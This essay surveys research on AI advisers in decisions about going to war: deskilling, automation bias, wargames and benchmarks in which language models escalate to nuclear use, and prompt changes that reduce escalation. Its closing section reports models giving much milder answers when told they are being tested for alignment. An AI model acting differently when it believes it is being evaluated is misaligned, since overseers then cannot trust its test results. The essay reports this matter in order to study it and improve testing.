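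The experiments lasted minutes, but officials may use an adviser for years. Erskine's 2025 report from the Australian National University, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects 19 policy briefs on how long-term use might affect decisions about going to war. The Australian Department of Defence funded the project. The briefs contain arguments and recommendations but little measurement, and their claims about lost skill are predictions.

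The main worry is that people who routinely accept an AI's output stop using their own expertise and then lose it. The formula shows why an organisation might not notice. Suppose the person's accuracy without help falls from 70 to 60 per cent over several years. If the AI is still 80 per cent accurate and the person can judge its advice as well as before, the team's accuracy falls only from 86.4 to 83.2 per cent. Most of the decline stays hidden until a cyberattack takes the AI offline, or a crisis arises unlike anything in its training data.

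People who lose expertise may also become worse at judging advice. If the same person switches half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, the team's accuracy drops to 70 per cent, the same as the person achieved alone at the start.

Jenny Davis, a sociologist who contributed to the report, recommends keeping experienced officers and intelligence specialists as the core decision-makers, with continuing training and assessment in their own field as well as in AI. Wargames would suit the assessment. If a staff normally plays with an AI adviser, organisers could remove it without notice in one game a year and compare the results over time. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, partly defends the loss of skill as a consequence of specialisation. Few navigators today practise with a sextant, and staff who no longer draft options by hand may get better at choosing between them. That defence works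 only if somebody can still do the job when the system fails.

Dobos and colleagues review a related fear, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Moral judgement needs practice, so soldiers who let a machine decide who is a threat may lose the ability to judge this themselves. The cadets in their study gave the machine's advice so little weight that this was unlikely to have happened to them, but the danger grows as advisers become good enough to rely on.

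Voters and courts cannot hold an AI model to account for a war, however well it reasons. Erskine argues that leaders may nonetheless come to imagine that an AI can bear some of the responsibility for going to war, and may treat its predictions as more certain than any judgement about the use of force can be. Either mistake would make a war seem easier to justify. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, think that chatbots make this worse because they sound human, so leaders may feel that a system has deliberated on their behalf and let them off the "moral hook".

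One result in Lushenko's survey fits this concern. Officers reported more trust in AI when they believed Congress should approve its use, and Lushenko suggests that such approval could help shield commanders from blame. But the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the officers may have valued oversight rather than protection from blame.

An organisation can also build automation bias into its routines, even if everyone in it is careful. Erskine and Davis warn that this happens when managers cut the time for checking AI output until the check becomes a formality. In Shereshevsky's example of targeting, a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, 50 targets take almost 17 hours. The organisation then has to hire more checkers, leave most of the targets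 alone or check faster, and checking faster is the easiest option for a commander under pressure.

Shereshevsky's deeper concern is that good advice could do harm even when people check it properly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. An adviser that removes this practical limit could lead to far more destruction without anybody breaking the law. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy less without such systems.

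The Australian report's remedies include telling leaders explicitly that responsibility stays with them, and designing systems that nobody could mistake for a responsible person. Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist, proposes an oversight body of technical, legal, military and ethical experts to advise on AI in decisions about force. Osoba warns that slow review could delay a state's decisions enough to weaken deterrence, so any such body would have to do most of its work before a crisis.

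A wargame could test a smaller remedy that takes seconds. In half the games, a named committee member would sign for each factual claim the group took from the AI. If signing makes people check more carefully, fewer planted errors should reach the final recommendation in those games.

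## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

An AI adviser that leans towards force could still influence a committee whose members sign for every fact they take from it. Its facts could all be correct, yet it might list the military options first, or describe a blockade as manageable and talks as weak. If nine deputies all ask the same model, its leaning reaches the whole committee, whereas the leanings of nine separate staff officers would partly cancel out.

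Researchers mostly look for such leanings by running games with only AI players or by asking a model to choose a response to a written crisis. These tests don't measure how people decide after getting a model's advice, but they are an easy way to examine that advice before anyone relies on it.

### Early games and Payne's tournament

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning that AI models may escalate crises. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing every day from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and no pattern predicted when, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reran part of the experiment. In rare cases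 a country used nuclear weapons.

GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five models not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The five also included the finished GPT-4, so the comparison is fairly close. It suggests that a model's raw training text makes it more likely to escalate and that RLHF partly counteracts this.

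In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, as the leader of one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model went through three steps before either side saw the other's move:

1. Reflect. It assessed the situation, whether the opponent's past actions had matched its announcements, and how good its own forecasts were.
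2. Forecast. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated its confidence.
3. Act. It announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match.

The possible actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each rung from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three rungs higher and told only the side that had made the move.

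### What the nuclear figures count

Payne reports that at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic attack on the enemy's cities in 76 per cent. The table gives the rate for each model. Each model filled 14 seats because it played both sides in the game against itself.

| Level reached (minimum score) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
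|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The "tactical use" row may overstate actual use. A tactical strike scores 450 and a threat to destroy cities scores 850, so the row would also count a model that only made the threat. Payne's appendix suggests that a state made such a threat three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and no one used one later in those games, nuclear weapons were still used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

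Strategic war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a set of tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule escalated both to strategic war.

Press and expert accounts were imprecise about some of these details. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models had repeatedly deployed tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the simulations. However, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its six seats in games without a deadline. Payne also counts only 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 moves in all. Panda and Reddie write that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, but both sides did so in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did in every game.

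The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing an adviser. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2's highest rung was typically 175, moving tactical weapons forward. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it was typically 900, and the model passed 450 in all eight of its seats. A staff that tried GPT-5.2 only on crises without deadlines might have judged it as cautious as the GPT-4 committee at George Mason. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

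Officials will ask an adviser what a rival will do next, so the models' forecasts matter too. In 6 to 11 per cent of its forecasts, each model underestimated its opponent's move by at least 200 points, the distance from a demonstration blast to a tactical nuclear strike. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The models were forecasting other models, so these error rates may not apply to human rivals.

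### Training text or the aim of the game

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of their training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer works discuss how to back down or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely become training data. Panda and Reddie offer this explanation as plausible but untested, and the behaviour of GPT-4-Base fits it. They also describe Payne as linking RLHF to escalation, but Payne hypothesises nearly the opposite, that RLHF holds a model back until defeat looks certain.

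In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the goals the game sets. They put two AI-played nuclear states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned into a nuclear war only when they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

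League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If that means three, a version with no nuclear use in any run could still have a true rate of nuclear use as high as 63 per cent. But three runs without nuclear use would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 95 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the contrast with Payne's games. They also note that their models, unlike Payne's, wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose running a single, unchanging model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

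The rules of Payne's games lend some support to their suspicion. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that their regime faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which Payne finds remarkable and somewhat alarming, but making one would have cost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The scoring would have penalized restraint whether or not rivals exploit a restrained state, so GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games are weak evidence for that theory, though Payne thinks they confirm it.

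An order to win also affects models that only give advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as strategic advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected victory. The enemy had no nuclear weapons, a launch won the game immediately, and the prompt did not mention deaths. Even when the country was certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English-language runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in that situation, but it did in 27 of 30 runs when the country was losing.

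These rates don't predict what a model would tell a real committee. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so an official who asked directly might have got a refusal. But the results show how easily a detail of the prompt can change the advice. When victory was certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the same English prompt told it to write the analysis in Japanese. Two allied staffs working in different languages might therefore get different advice from the same model.

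### Menus and assigned characters

Multiple-choice questions make models' answers easy to count, but they leave out bargains. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, written for CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation. On arms control, the original options were only to cooperate or not. Models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

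An official who asks a model to choose between two plans could therefore miss a conditional offer that the model would have suggested if asked an open question. Asking the open question before comparing the plans would avoid this with little extra effort.

The character a prompt assigns also affects how a model behaves, as it did with the personas in the CIA's game. Payne described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini played this leader and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive habits, so the description explains only some of the behaviour.

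### Advice to different countries

A year earlier, CSIS and Scale AI had published a broader benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into each scenario produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

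The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* also lists France among the countries that received more aggressive advice. This tendency could mislead an American team by leading the model to recommend a firm move and, if it also shaped the model's forecasts, to predict a mild reaction from Beijing. The benchmark did not test forecasts, so the second effect is only a possibility.

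The 2026 benchmark tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half were about escalation in a crisis, and in those the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

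In the second benchmark, models recommended a nuclear option least often to the United States, in 10 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 31 per cent for North Korea. The two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict, because the second counted only nuclear options and a model might still recommend conventional force to Washington more readily than to others. Some of the differences between countries may also be sensible. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small follow-up test, models advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first in a quarter of their answers.

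Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. An agency that plans to use an AI adviser in treaty talks would therefore learn little from the adviser's behaviour in crisis games.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular question. An official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation, but if nine deputies each ask separately, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will see it. That deputy might argue for the threat without knowing that the same model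 had given other deputies different advice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times more often than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, so consistency isn't a sign of safety.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game, which starts without an invasion or a cyberattack, using Mistral 7B, the small model from the CIA's trial game. They changed the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. The table shows the average escalation score for each country over ten simulations.

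| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. General knowledge about escalation had little effect, but making the model write a short private analysis before acting had a large one. In Touchent's game, written analysis in English had the opposite effect and made a launch more likely. The results may differ because Elbaum and Panter directed the analysis towards risk, while Touchent asked for analysis in general, in a game that rewarded only winning.

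Lowering the temperature is a less reliable way to reduce escalation than the table suggests. It makes a model pick its most likely answer more often, so a model whose most likely answer is a blockade will recommend a blockade more consistently. It probably helped in this game because the escalation came partly from rare, extreme moves. Nuclear escalation scored 60 points and peace talks −2, so even a few fewer nuclear strikes could lower the average considerably. The 2025 CSIS benchmark set the temperature to zero, and the models still differed widely in how much escalation they recommended.

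Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because it comes from one small model in one game. The scores also don't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always surrendered would score very well. An adviser instructed only to de-escalate might never propose a firm warning like those the George Mason deputies gave China.

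The instructions would be easy to add to a real adviser and would probably change what it writes. Whether they would improve a committee's decisions is unknown, because no people took part. The version that balances goals and risks lets the adviser recommend a firm response, so it seems a better default than the one that asks only about de-escalation. The committee should see the wording of either version, because otherwise its author would be steering the advice without the members' knowledge, even if the aim was to make the advice safer.

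### Testing an adviser in advance

An agency could test a model for these leanings before a crisis, but the wording of the test can affect the result. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader. Each rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war to change another government's policy. The question had 32 versions, one for each combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model answered every version ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

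That sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on the scores of 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the most influence for 12 of them. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

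The result does not show that the models were deceiving anyone, because the sentence mentions human values as well as a test, and the models may have treated it as an instruction to be humane. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects. A third condition, in which the models are told they are being tested on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, could separate them.

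Either explanation is a problem for an agency that announces its safety tests. If the agency approved any adviser that scored below 10, the average model in Chupilkin's experiment would pass an announced test and fail an unannounced one. Officials in a real crisis would not begin their questions with a reminder about human values, so the model would advise them as it did in the unannounced test.

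A better test would use questions that staff typed during earlier exercises and run each one several times with and without the announcement. The agency could treat a large gap between the two sets of answers as a warning. It could also add a deadline to half the questions, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under deadlines in Payne's games. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.
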